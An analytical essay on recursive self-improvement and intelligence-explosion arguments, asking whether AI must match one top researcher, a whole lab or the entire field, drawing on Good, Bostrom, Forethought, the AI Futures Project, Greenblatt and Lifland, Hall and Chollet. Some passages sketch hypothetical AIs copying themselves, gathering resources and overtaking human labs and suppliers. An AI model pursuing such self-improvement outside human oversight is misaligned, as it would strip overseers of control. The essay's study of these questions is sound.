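# Does recursive self-improvement require AI to outperform research organizations, or only individual researchers?

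## Recursive self-improvement and what "human level" leaves open

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1959 and again in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress. Most later arguments for very fast AI progress build on some version of that claim.

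Accounts of recursive self-improvement usually have AI reaching "human level" at building AI, but no single person builds a leading AI model. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, puts the workforce of each leading American AI company in the single-digit thousands, and those companies depend on published research, shared software and chips that other people design and make. So "human level" could mean the level of one very good researcher, of a company, or of a whole field. AI might reach the level of one researcher years before that of a whole field, or it might pass all three levels within months. Which level matters for recursive self-improvement is a separate question from when AI will reach it.

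The everyday, partial version of recursive self-improvement is called AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers now do when building AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report, that some observers take the growing use of AI inside leading AI companies as evidence that full automation is on the way. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Technical primer* (2026) that by late 2026 AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with humans directing the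 experiments.

The AI Security Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the fully automated case, with no human intervention. The definition above also allows human involvement, because a self-improvement loop that includes people can still speed up.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The first version was short. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can set it to work designing an even better one, and an explosion will clearly follow. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, replaced "good enough" with a definition, and the argument took the form that people still quote:

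1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the last step unquestionable and thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't affect whether the steps follow from one another.

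The argument for recursive self-improvement seems to be that people built the machine and the machine is a better designer than people, so it can build something better than itself. This works if one person built the machine, because a designer who surpasses that person should be able to surpass that person's work. But if a thousand people built it, "people" means the whole team in the first premise and each individual in the second. A machine might be a better AI researcher than every individual at a laboratory and still be unable, working alone, to produce the next model as fast as the laboratory would have.

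Let *d*(*x*) stand for how well *x* designs AI, where *x* can be a machine, a person or a group. Good's definition gives *d*(machine) > *d*(person) for every person. For a machine that a group built, the conclusion requires something like *d*(machine) ≥ *d*(group). The first implies the second only if groups are no better at designing AI than their best member, which is probably false, since AI companies spend heavily on employing many researchers.

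The word "far" offers a way to rescue the argument on its own terms, because a machine that surpassed every person by a wide enough margin would surpass the group too. But the definition doesn't specify how wide that margin must be. The cruder wording of 1959 avoids this problem, since "good enough" to design a better machine is exactly the right condition. It still leaves open whether the machine needs the ability of one clever person or of a whole institution.

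The same gap appears when the argument is applied to organizations. A large laboratory already surpasses any one person at designing AI, and it designs better AI every year. If surpassing every individual were enough, the explosion should have begun some time ago. One natural reply is that, until recently, laboratories produced better models but not better laboratories, because their staff remained human and could not be copied or sped up. This reply is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on particular features of software rather than on being "smarter than any man", and Good's premises do not mention those features.

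So the argument needs another premise. The one people most often supply has two parts:

- **Copying.** Once one such machine exists, its owners can run many copies of it, a copy being one running instance of a model.
- **Coordination.** The copies, working together, get at least as much done as a human group of the same size and individual ability would.

If each copy is at least as good as the best researcher, there are as many copies as researchers, and the copies work together at least as well, then they match the laboratory. Later writers often make these assumptions from the start. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes Good's definition but has hundreds of millions of AI systems doing the research, and concludes that they could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*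 (2013), Yudkowsky instead uses the word "agency" rather than "agent", explaining in a footnote that he wants to include well-coordinated groups and avoid assuming a single intelligence.

Copying looks like the safer assumption, since copying software is cheap, but running the copies can be expensive. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that a project could run thousands of copies of a system that needs only a personal computer for about a million dollars, while scaling up one that needs a supercomputer would cost far more. Coordination is harder to judge. Bostrom expects software to do well at it because of its motives and memory. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would have none of the conflicting interests that slow human organizations down. A billion copies could also periodically pool their databases, so that each knows what any of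 them learned in the past hour. These would be real advantages, but they would not guard against a mistake that every copy makes, and sharing a goal would not help the copies notice it.

### Bostrom's forms, baselines and crossover

Much of the current vocabulary comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he divides it into three forms.

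Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A mind running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence is made up of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

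Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter, surpassing humans by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees or dolphins.

Each of these is a different way to close the gap in Good's argument. One machine could outdo a laboratory by doing a thousand researchers' worth of thinking in the same time. Many machines could outdo it together, or one could be so much more insightful that the laboratory's larger numbers would not matter. Bostrom gives a rough account of where each is strongest. Speed helps most with long sequences of steps that must be done in order. Numbers help most when a problem breaks into parts that people can work on side by side and check separately, or when it calls for many different skills. Quality might be the only thing that works on problems whose parts all depend on one another and that offer no intermediate results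 to check. Bostrom remarks that an office building full of hack writers would probably not produce *In Search of Lost Time*. How far copies can substitute for better minds therefore depends on the nature of AI research, particularly how much of it can be divided into separate parts.

Bostrom defines superintelligence in general relative to the best individual minds, but collective superintelligence relative to collectives as they existed in the early twenty-first century. A thousand AI copies that together exactly matched a leading laboratory would far exceed any one person but still not count as a collective superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that present-day humanity could already look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene.

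To describe the takeoff, Bostrom plots machine capability over time and marks several levels on the curve. The *human baseline* is the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. The *civilization baseline* is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both at their 2014 levels, so they do not rise as people improve. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends at "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond the civilization baseline. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. In discussions of AI research, takeoff more often means the period when AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and forecasts differ on when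 it starts and how fast it is.

The human baseline is a typical adult rather than a leading scientist, which is low for this purpose. Most typical adults would contribute little to a frontier AI project, so a machine could reach the baseline and still be no use in a laboratory. The baseline also covers general competence, not only research ability, so a machine could be an excellent AI researcher and remain below it in other respects.

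Somewhere on the way up comes the *crossover*, the point beyond which the system's own work, and not the work of others, mainly drives its further improvement. Bostrom's reasoning starts from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from three places: the system itself, the project that is building it, and the rest of the world, whose chips and published ideas the project can use. The crossover arrives when

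*O*(system) > *O*(project) + *O*(world).

After that point, each gain in the system's ability proportionally increases the effort going into the next gain. Bostrom expects explosive growth under a fairly wide range of assumptions about recalcitrance.

Bostrom's condition for the explosive phase sets a much higher bar than Good's premises, because it compares the machine with a whole project plus whatever the outside world contributes, rather than with any one man. In the first phase, between the human baseline and the crossover, most of the improvement still comes from people. The bar may rise during this phase, since a promising project attracts more researchers and money. The crossover could still fall well short of the civilization baseline, because most of humanity's intellect is not at work on any particular AI system.

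The inequality also adds the contributions together, which works if an hour of the machine's work can replace an hour of a person's. It works less well if the machine writes nearly all the code while three people decide what is worth building, because the project can't continue without them, however large the machine's share of the effort. Bostrom seems to have recognized this, since the text describing the crossover requires the system to dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement", which would exclude a system that leads in coding but trails in judgment. Omitting that phrase makes the crossover sound much easier to reach than it is.

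### Three thresholds

Bostrom's levels concern intelligence in general. For AI research specifically, three narrower ones are more useful.

The **individual threshold** is the point at which one AI system does AI research as well as one top human researcher. To test it, a laboratory could give one copy of the system and one of its best researchers the same broad problem, the same computing budget and the same six months, and have senior colleagues judge the results without knowing whose they are. The problem has to be broad because much of what makes a researcher excellent is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and giving them a finished experimental plan would leave that skill untested.

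The **organization threshold** is the point at which AI systems, without human researchers, advance AI at least as fast as a leading human laboratory with the same computing power. To test this, two laboratories would start from the same model with the same number of chips, one staffed by people and the other entirely by AI, and outsiders would compare their progress after a year. The human laboratory should work without AI agents, because otherwise the standard would rise with every new model. Bostrom avoided this problem by fixing the baselines to 2014.

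The **field threshold** is the point at which AI systems advance AI at least as fast as the whole human research community and its suppliers do. An AI-run laboratory could win the race just described while relying on other people's papers, open-source software and chip designs. Testing for the field threshold would mean cutting the laboratory off from all new human work of this kind, having AI do the equivalent work, and seeing whether progress kept up with the human field outside.

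Nobody is likely to run the second or third test in such a clean form, but both are useful for distinguishing claims that are often mixed up in reports of progress toward "automated AI research". Three of these claims are especially easy to confuse.

One meaning of "human level" is that AI can replace an individual employee. An AI that takes over one engineer's job works on problems that other people chose, with tools that other people maintain, and a reviewer will catch some of its errors. Because the other employees make up for what the AI lacks, a company might be able to replace any one of its staff this way but not all of them at once. Conversely, a large group of copies might organize research so differently that it matched the company's output even though no single copy could do any one person's job.

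Another is that AI can match a whole laboratory at equal computing power, and a third is that it can do so at equal cost. These two differ because AI researchers run on the same kind of chips that they need for experiments, so they use computing power that human researchers would leave free. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human laboratory spends $8 billion a year on computing, all of it for experiments, and $2 billion on staff, and that an AI staff able to do the same work uses $1 billion of computing. At equal computing power, the AI laboratory has $7 billion left for experiments, so its researchers must be somewhat better than the humans to keep up. At equal cost, it can also spend the salary money on chips, which leaves $9 billion for experiments, so its researchers can be somewhat worse than the humans and still keep up.

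If the AI staff needs $3 billion of computing instead, the AI laboratory has $5 billion or $7 billion left for experiments, depending on the basis, and both are less than the human laboratory's $8 billion. AI researchers at a given skill level could therefore be ahead of a human laboratory or behind it, depending on what the comparison holds fixed and how much computing they need to think.

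## The view that matching one top researcher is enough

People who hold this view expect that once an AI system matches one top researcher, running many copies of it will match a research organization almost at once. Few of them think a single copy could keep up with a laboratory. Their argument works only if the copies are cheap to run, and there are estimates of that cost.

### From one researcher to a workforce

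Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most explicit estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The report considers systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. For the frontier systems of early 2025, Forethought estimated that those chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

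A rule of thumb for language models gives a number of the same size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that a model learns) for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If training covered *D* tokens and lasted *T* seconds, and each copy produces *v* tokens a second, the training chips can run

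*N* = 6*D* / (2*Tv*) = 3*D* / (*Tv*)

copies. The size of the model cancels out. With 15 trillion tokens, 100 days of training and 10 tokens a second, *N* is about 520,000. The real number would be somewhat lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

Forethought expected the number of copies to grow. Under the scaling rule it uses, a developer with *Z* times more computing for training makes the model √*Z* times larger and trains it on √*Z* times more data. Each copy needs √*Z* times more computing to run, so the training chips can run √*Z* times as many copies. A hundredfold increase in training computing therefore gives ten times as many copies. Forethought thought the number would reach many millions within a few years, assuming developers used efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones.

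By comparison, Forethought guesses that the world has hundreds of thousands of researchers working on AI software. Fourteen major AI conferences recorded 63,000 attendances in 2023, and the largest had 16,000, so the number of people who went to at least one is between the two. Most researchers go to none in a given year. Most also don't work on the most advanced systems, and few are as good as the best. A developer whose system matched a top researcher could therefore run more copies of it than the field has researchers, and every copy would be as good as a top researcher.

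However, a copy might have to think for a very long time to match a human expert. Forethought considers a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, roughly the staff of one leading company. Forethought replies that this would not last, because the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or five years, which is a long delay between matching one researcher and having a large workforce. Forethought expects the gap to close in months or a few years, because AI would already be speeding up the research.

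The copies would also have advantages that no human staff has. They need no recruiting or training, and they can work day and night. A developer could have one copy draw up a research plan and then duplicate it, so that every member of the team starts with the same understanding of the plan. If a line of work went badly, the developer could go back to a saved version. Forethought also points out that AI is unlikely to reach human level at every research task at once. By the time it matched experts at the tasks hardest to automate, it would probably be far ahead of them at many others.

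### How good the human competition is

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that human groups are weaker than their numbers suggest. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. An AI team could have copied chess skill from one player to all the others, while the human players could only talk to each other. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussions during the game.

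It is also a strange example for this view, because the team lost to one exceptional player but still played better than any of its own members, which is the reason to doubt that AI only has to match one member of a laboratory.

Yudkowsky thinks scientists have much the same trouble as the chess team. They spend many years in school, which is slow compared with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". They explain their ideas in speech, they sleep, and their institutions sometimes discard good contributions. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, but Yudkowsky sees no matching rise in the pace of real progress. A startup of ten people often seems to him about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand.

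Whether copies of an AI would scale better than human scientists depends on why science scales so badly. Copies might avoid the difficulty if it comes from human stubbornness, competition for status or slow communication, but they would share it if problems keep getting harder or discoveries have to come one after another. Yudkowsky accepts that if either of the last two explanations is right, AI would not scale much better than human scientists working in parallel. He finds the explanations that blame human institutions more plausible, but admits that the sociology of science is "not really the author's field".

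Speed might help where discoveries have to come in order. More engineers could not have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, but faster engineers could have gone from one to the other sooner. Speed helps only if thinking is what limits the work. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night so its researchers can sleep. If it does, it must be limited more by people than by instruments. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute of telescope time. AI research seems closer to astronomy, since AI companies have every reason to keep their chips busy all night. This counts against the view that faster researchers would transform it.

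### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, describes progress toward automated research as a series of milestones. Their detailed definitions require more than matching the best individual, although the milestones at first appear to make only that comparison.

The superhuman coder milestone comes from *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, part of the *AI 2027* work. A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing them. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, the *AI Futures Model*, keeps this milestone but uses an easier one, the automated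 coder, as its main measure for coding. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes the automated coder milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Milestone | What the AI must match, in the December 2025 version | Computing it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The project's coders, if all were as good as the best one, each worked 30 times faster, and there were 30 copies of each | 5% of the company's total |
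| Automated coder | The project's actual human coding staff, working without AI | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The research taste of the project's human researchers, if each were as skilled as the top one; it must also be an automated coder | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | A researcher as far above the top human as twice the gap between the top human and the median; it must also be an automated coder | The same |

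Only the superintelligent AI researcher is defined purely by its distance from the best individual. The AI Futures Project measures that distance in standard deviations, *s*, above the median researcher at the project:

*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)]

The median researcher is at zero on this scale, so the AI must be three times as far above the median as the top human is. If the top human is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. No laboratory has ever employed a researcher that good, so the definition is based on how rare one would be among an unlimited number of researchers drawn from parallel Earths.

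The superhuman AI researcher is the important milestone for the copying argument. The AI Futures Project describes it both as an AI whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher and as one that can fully automate AI research and development, "making all human researchers obsolete". Only the second description is of a whole organization rather than one excellent researcher. The detailed definition also uses the organizational standard, since it requires the AI to do as well as an entire staff whose members are each as skilled as the best human researcher.

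In the *AI 2027* version, the superhuman AI researcher had to match the project's best researchers if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The newer version drops both multipliers, which leaves it close to the organization threshold. It also allows the AI only about 6% of the company's computing for choosing research and writing code, with the rest going to experiments, training and everything else.

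### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) consider how much such a workforce would speed up a company's research by first asking how much a worse one would slow it down. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
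|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Like a frontier company that had expanded rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp represents a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research, with 200,000 copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Each copy does 50 years of work in a calendar year. Everything else is 50 times slower relative to that work, so 10 million chips running for the year provide only as much computing as 200,000 chips running for 50 years.

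SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, no one above the median, and one week to work instead of a year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by about 50 again, raises staff quality again and increases staff numbers by a much larger factor than the first step did. So it should speed up progress by a similar amount, at least about tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do terribly but AutomatedCorp would do only a little better than NormalCorp has to explain why the present level of human speed and skill is special.

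Greenblatt and Lifland make a large allowance for crowding. They use a parallelization exponent λ, where multiplying the number of researchers working at once by n multiplies the pace of progress by n^λ. They set λ = 0.7 for a fivefold cut in staff and λ = 0.3 for a fiftyfold increase, so the cut slows progress by a factor of about 3.1 (5^0.7) and the increase speeds it up by a factor of about 3.2 (50^0.3). Because fifty times the staff counts as only about three times the labor, most of the expected speedup has to come from speed and quality.

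AI researchers could each be as good as any individual human and still do worse than a human group, because with less cognitive diversity (difference in how people represent problems and search for solutions) they might miss the best ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland explicitly assume that someone has solved this problem. Their thought experiment therefore estimates how fast progress would be if copies already worked well as a group, and it cannot show that matching the best individual is enough.

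### Objections to the symmetry

The most natural objection is that gaining labor may help much less than losing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland compare research to growing wheat on a fixed amount of land: a hundred times less water would ruin the harvest, while a hundred times more would do little good. A simple formula behaves in this way:

progress = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*)

Here *L* is research labor, *C* is computing, and both start at 1. Cutting labor to a tenth makes progress 5.5 times slower, but multiplying it by ten makes progress only 1.8 times faster. If research works like this, AutomatedCorp's speedup could be disappointing even if SlowCorp would be hopelessly slow.

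Greenblatt answers that one of the inputs to AI research has already changed greatly without progress stalling. Research in 2025 used over ten million times as much computing as in 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet helped start the deep learning boom. Companies also can't pay for staff who think much faster, so there is no reason to suppose that they have already reached the ideal balance between thinking and computing. Greenblatt imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and no better at research than a median human researcher, but who have about as much computing. To them, a human laboratory would look like AutomatedCorp. They could also argue that more labor would hardly help, and they would presumably be wrong. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the present must be special, but it doesn't answer someone with direct evidence that chips already limit research.

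One reader of the essay objected that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, while today's methods suit a very different ratio. SlowCorp would do badly if it started today. If the field had always worked with so few people, it would have automated much more of its testing and designed training runs to finish in a day. A SlowCorp with methods like these would still be slower than a real laboratory, but how much slower is very hard to guess. If it would do better than Greenblatt supposes, the tenfold figure is too high. AutomatedCorp would also have to adjust its methods, though its staff would have 50 years of working time to do so.

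Another reader questioned the evidence from the history of computing, arguing that progress is limited by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments did not rise ten-million-fold, and the growth since AlexNet is weak evidence of what happens when they are scarce. Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that this would require lessons from smaller experiments to stop carrying over to larger models, which seemed a bit implausible to him. The reader asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. Another commenter noted that many ideas help small models but fail in large ones, and guessed that companies usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final scale. Greenblatt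 agreed that methods often fail to transfer but pointed out that some old ones, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are still in use.

Greenblatt had another answer, which I find stronger because it doesn't depend on small experiments predicting large ones.

An AI laboratory could build smaller models so that it could run many experiments at close to full size. In Greenblatt's example, the laboratory uses about 1,000 times less computing for training, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research on the smaller models went 20 times faster, the laboratory would recover that loss in about three months. The reader who had raised the problem accepted this as a plausible strategy. It fails if the abilities that matter appear only in very large models.

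One commenter objected that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over and would get harder to manage as their number grew, and so expected a speedup nearer to 10 than 20. Greenblatt replied that even if labor grew only as the number of staff to the power of 0.4, which he considered harsh, fifty times the staff would be worth about five times the labor, and that the copies would also be 50 times faster.

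### What the view has to assume

Copies must be able to divide research usefully. Forethought's large numbers depend on this much more than the slow corporations argument does. A million copies working at human speed would be 250 times NormalCorp's 4,000 researchers. With λ = 0.7, they would supply nearly 50 times as much labor, but with λ = 0.3, only about five times as much. Forethought expects crowding to be a smaller problem for AI than for people because copies can share databases and start from the same state.

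Copies that start from the same state are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which is the weakness of Bostrom's copy clan. The view holds only if these correlated errors are mild or developers find cheap ways to make copies differ. Experiments on groups of AI agents can test this better than thought experiments can.

Finally, labor has to be a real constraint on progress. The AI Futures Project itself expects better automated coding to matter less as computing power for experiments becomes the limit, so its model gives a lot of weight to research taste. Even if computing power were the only limit, AI could still reach the organization threshold, which requires only matching a human laboratory with the same computing power. But running more copies would then barely speed up the AI laboratory.

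## The view that AI must outdo a research organization or a whole field

Groups build advanced technology, and usually no member could have built it alone. People who hold this view conclude that a self-improving AI must outdo a group, but they disagree about which one. The weak claim is that AI must outdo the team that built it. The middle claim is that it must outdo a whole laboratory (the organization threshold). The strong claim is that it must outdo the entire field and its suppliers (the field threshold).

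### From the team to the laboratory

Some people who expect a very fast takeoff accept the weak claim. Salamon (2011), of the nonprofit Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), expected a feedback loop once an AI is better at AI design "than the team of programmers that brought it to that point". Accepting this claim hardly undermines the argument for an intelligence explosion, because Salamon also expected a large population of sped-up AIs to do the improving.

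In 2011, one could easily picture that team as a few programmers. At a leading AI company today, outperforming the team means outperforming something close to the whole laboratory.

The middle claim follows from a more skeptical argument, which critics of the intelligence explosion were already making in 2012. They held that organizations are superhuman intelligences that improve themselves. A company pursues goals, does things none of its members could do, and can raise money to buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research. On this view, a new AI would face established rivals that also improve themselves, are already good at AI research and use AI.

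Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, did not think organizations counted as superhuman intelligences. He defined superhuman intelligence as being at least as good as people at nearly every skill they use to reach their goals, including proving theorems, composing music and manipulating other people. An oil company is better than any person at drilling wells, but it isn't better at writing novels. Muehlhauser added that organizations rely on human brains, whose size is limited by the skull, while an AI's hardware could fill a warehouse.

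That is a sensible way to use the word "superintelligence", but breadth doesn't matter for this question. A laboratory can be hard to beat at AI research without being good at writing novels. AI research is the only relevant item on Muehlhauser's list of things that organizations usually aren't best at, and including it was more plausible in 2012 than it is now, when large companies build the leading models. The remark about skulls is a better reason to expect AI to overtake laboratories eventually, but it doesn't establish how good the AI must be when it does.

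### Whether corporations are superintelligent

AISafety.info, an introductory site that the video maker Robert Miles founded, gives a more careful reply based on Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be split into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

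Even if all of this is true, a laboratory could still be hard to beat at AI research. Unlike a crowd of average physicists, it employs some of the best researchers in the world, along with many other people who test their ideas, write the code and notice when something has gone wrong. An AI that matched the best of those researchers would equal the laboratory on insight but be behind it on everything else, at least until it had copies. To win on insight alone, it would have to be better than the laboratory's best researcher by enough to make up for all the help that researcher gets.

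The point about speed weakens the middle claim more, because no human organization could copy the advantage of a very fast AI. But as with Yudkowsky's astronomers, speed helps much less when the work has to wait for equipment.

A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* proposed a stricter test for superintelligence. An agent is "instrumentally efficient", relative to an observer, if the observer can never find a better way to reach the agent's goals than the one it chooses. Modern chess programs are efficient relative to human players, so when a program makes a strange move, even a grandmaster should conclude that the move is good. Corporations fail the test badly. Their share prices often rise when they fire a chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had seen the mistake but could not correct it. Another commenter answered that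 efficiency is relative, and that we might still learn from past attempts to constrain powerful institutions in advance.

But it is much easier to spot a mistake than to do the work. An investor who correctly thinks that a chip company has the wrong chief executive still can't design its chips. Similarly, a laboratory could waste half its money on bad projects and remain far ahead of any one researcher. Because of that waste, though, a group of AI systems could outperform the laboratory by being better organized, even if none of them were cleverer than its staff.

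One commenter on the same page made the middle claim, that an AI should be at least on the level of a large scientific institute to improve itself, since the level of one human is probably not enough. The commenter set a higher bar for really changing human life, saying that an AI should outdo all the human science of the last hundred years, perhaps 10 to 100 times faster. These requirements are separate, since an AI could improve itself quickly and still take a long time to transform a field like medicine, where experiments on patients take years.

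### Hall's community of scientists

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had another reason to think that one mind is not enough: it can get stuck. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he asked whether any learning system can keep improving itself without limit. The record at the time was discouraging, since AM and Eurisko, which came closer than most programs to open-ended learning, looked promising and then stopped making progress.

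One reason to expect this is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some kinds of answer over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but it also makes the learner more likely to settle on an answer that is merely better than the nearby alternatives. Hall thought that even a mind with unlimited memory and lifespan might get stuck in this way.

Individual scientists often have the wrong bias, but the scientific community can try many biases until someone has one that fits. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when most geologists rejected it.

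A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each researcher has a 1% chance of approaching a problem in the right way. If 500 researchers have independent biases, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

If 500 copies of one AI all share the same bias, the chance is still 1%. Real cases would fall in between, because human researchers learn from the same textbooks and developers can give copies different instructions.

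Hall concluded that AIs must reach the level of research scientists, and that "there must be a community of them", before self-improvement can feed back without limit. This would make the takeoff slower than people had imagined. But the AI community would not have to outperform the human one to meet this requirement. Hall also thought that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. If so, the gap between the individual threshold and the organization threshold could be quite short, provided the members of the artificial community differ enough.

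Another of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow start was a prediction that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming is one of the jobs that AI has taken over fastest.

### Trading with the research community

A year later, Hall made an economic argument in "Engineering Utopia", a workshop paper for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Its main point, which Tyler quotes in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, is that an AI that isn't a hardware expert should do whatever it does best, perhaps software, and trade for better hardware. Hall argued that the AI might get better at making chips, but Intel would too, so the AI would always be better off buying them.

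This is the principle of comparative advantage from economics, and it holds even if the AI is better than Intel at everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one month the AI can make 100 units of progress on software or 20 on chips, while the chipmaker can make 1 unit on software or 10 on chips. For each unit of chip progress, the AI gives up 5 units of software progress, while the chipmaker gives up only 0.1. Both sides gain if the AI trades the chipmaker between 0.1 and 5 units of software progress for each unit of chip progress.

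The word "always" is too strong, though. In this example the chipmaker can supply only 10 units a month, so an AI that needs 50 has to wait or do some of the work itself. Tyler expects an AI to start by buying chips and then offer Intel a technology-sharing deal. If regulators blocked the deal, the AI might find Intel too slow, develop its own chips and overtake Intel.

Hall also argued that an AI would have to spend most of its resources on earning a living, which would leave little for self-improvement. Tyler replies that a small fraction of a very large income is still an enormous research budget. In the book *Beyond AI*, Hall claimed that the first AI computer scientist would add only one more scientist to the field. Tyler answers that its owners could clone it.

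According to prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, Hall thought AIs would trade with people while there were few AIs, but only among themselves once there were enough of them and they had the technology.

The trade argument seems to me to weaken the strong claim, though people sometimes use it as support on the grounds that the AI needs the rest of the field. If an AI can buy chips, it doesn't have to be better than the chip industry to improve itself, any more than a human laboratory does. But it loses control over the pace, because it depends on how fast its suppliers work.

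Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that many stories of very fast takeoff are circular, because they seem to assume abilities far beyond the human level at the start of self-improvement. Improving a large program usually means rethinking what the program should do, which takes general competence as well as coding skill. An AI is therefore unlikely to be vastly better at large-scale programming than at everything else. This is a fair criticism of stories in which one brilliant program rewrites itself overnight, but it has less force against scenarios that start with a hundred thousand copies of a good researcher.

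### Chollet's argument from civilization

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made the strong claim in an essay in 2017. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science.
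2. So no individual can build a superhuman AI, but civilization as a whole may do so over a long time.
3. An AI that civilization builds in this way will be no more able to design an AI greater than itself than any of us is.
4. It will instead contribute to civilization, which will keep improving its AI at a roughly steady pace.

The first two steps are plausible, but the third doesn't follow. The AI could be a very large number of copies with access to the same books and computers, rather than the equivalent of one person. It could also depend on civilization without having to outdo it. An AI company couldn't build anything without electricity, universities and chipmakers, yet it produces a better model every year without being better than all of them combined. An AI that took the company's place would only have to do the company's work, provided everyone else carried on as before.

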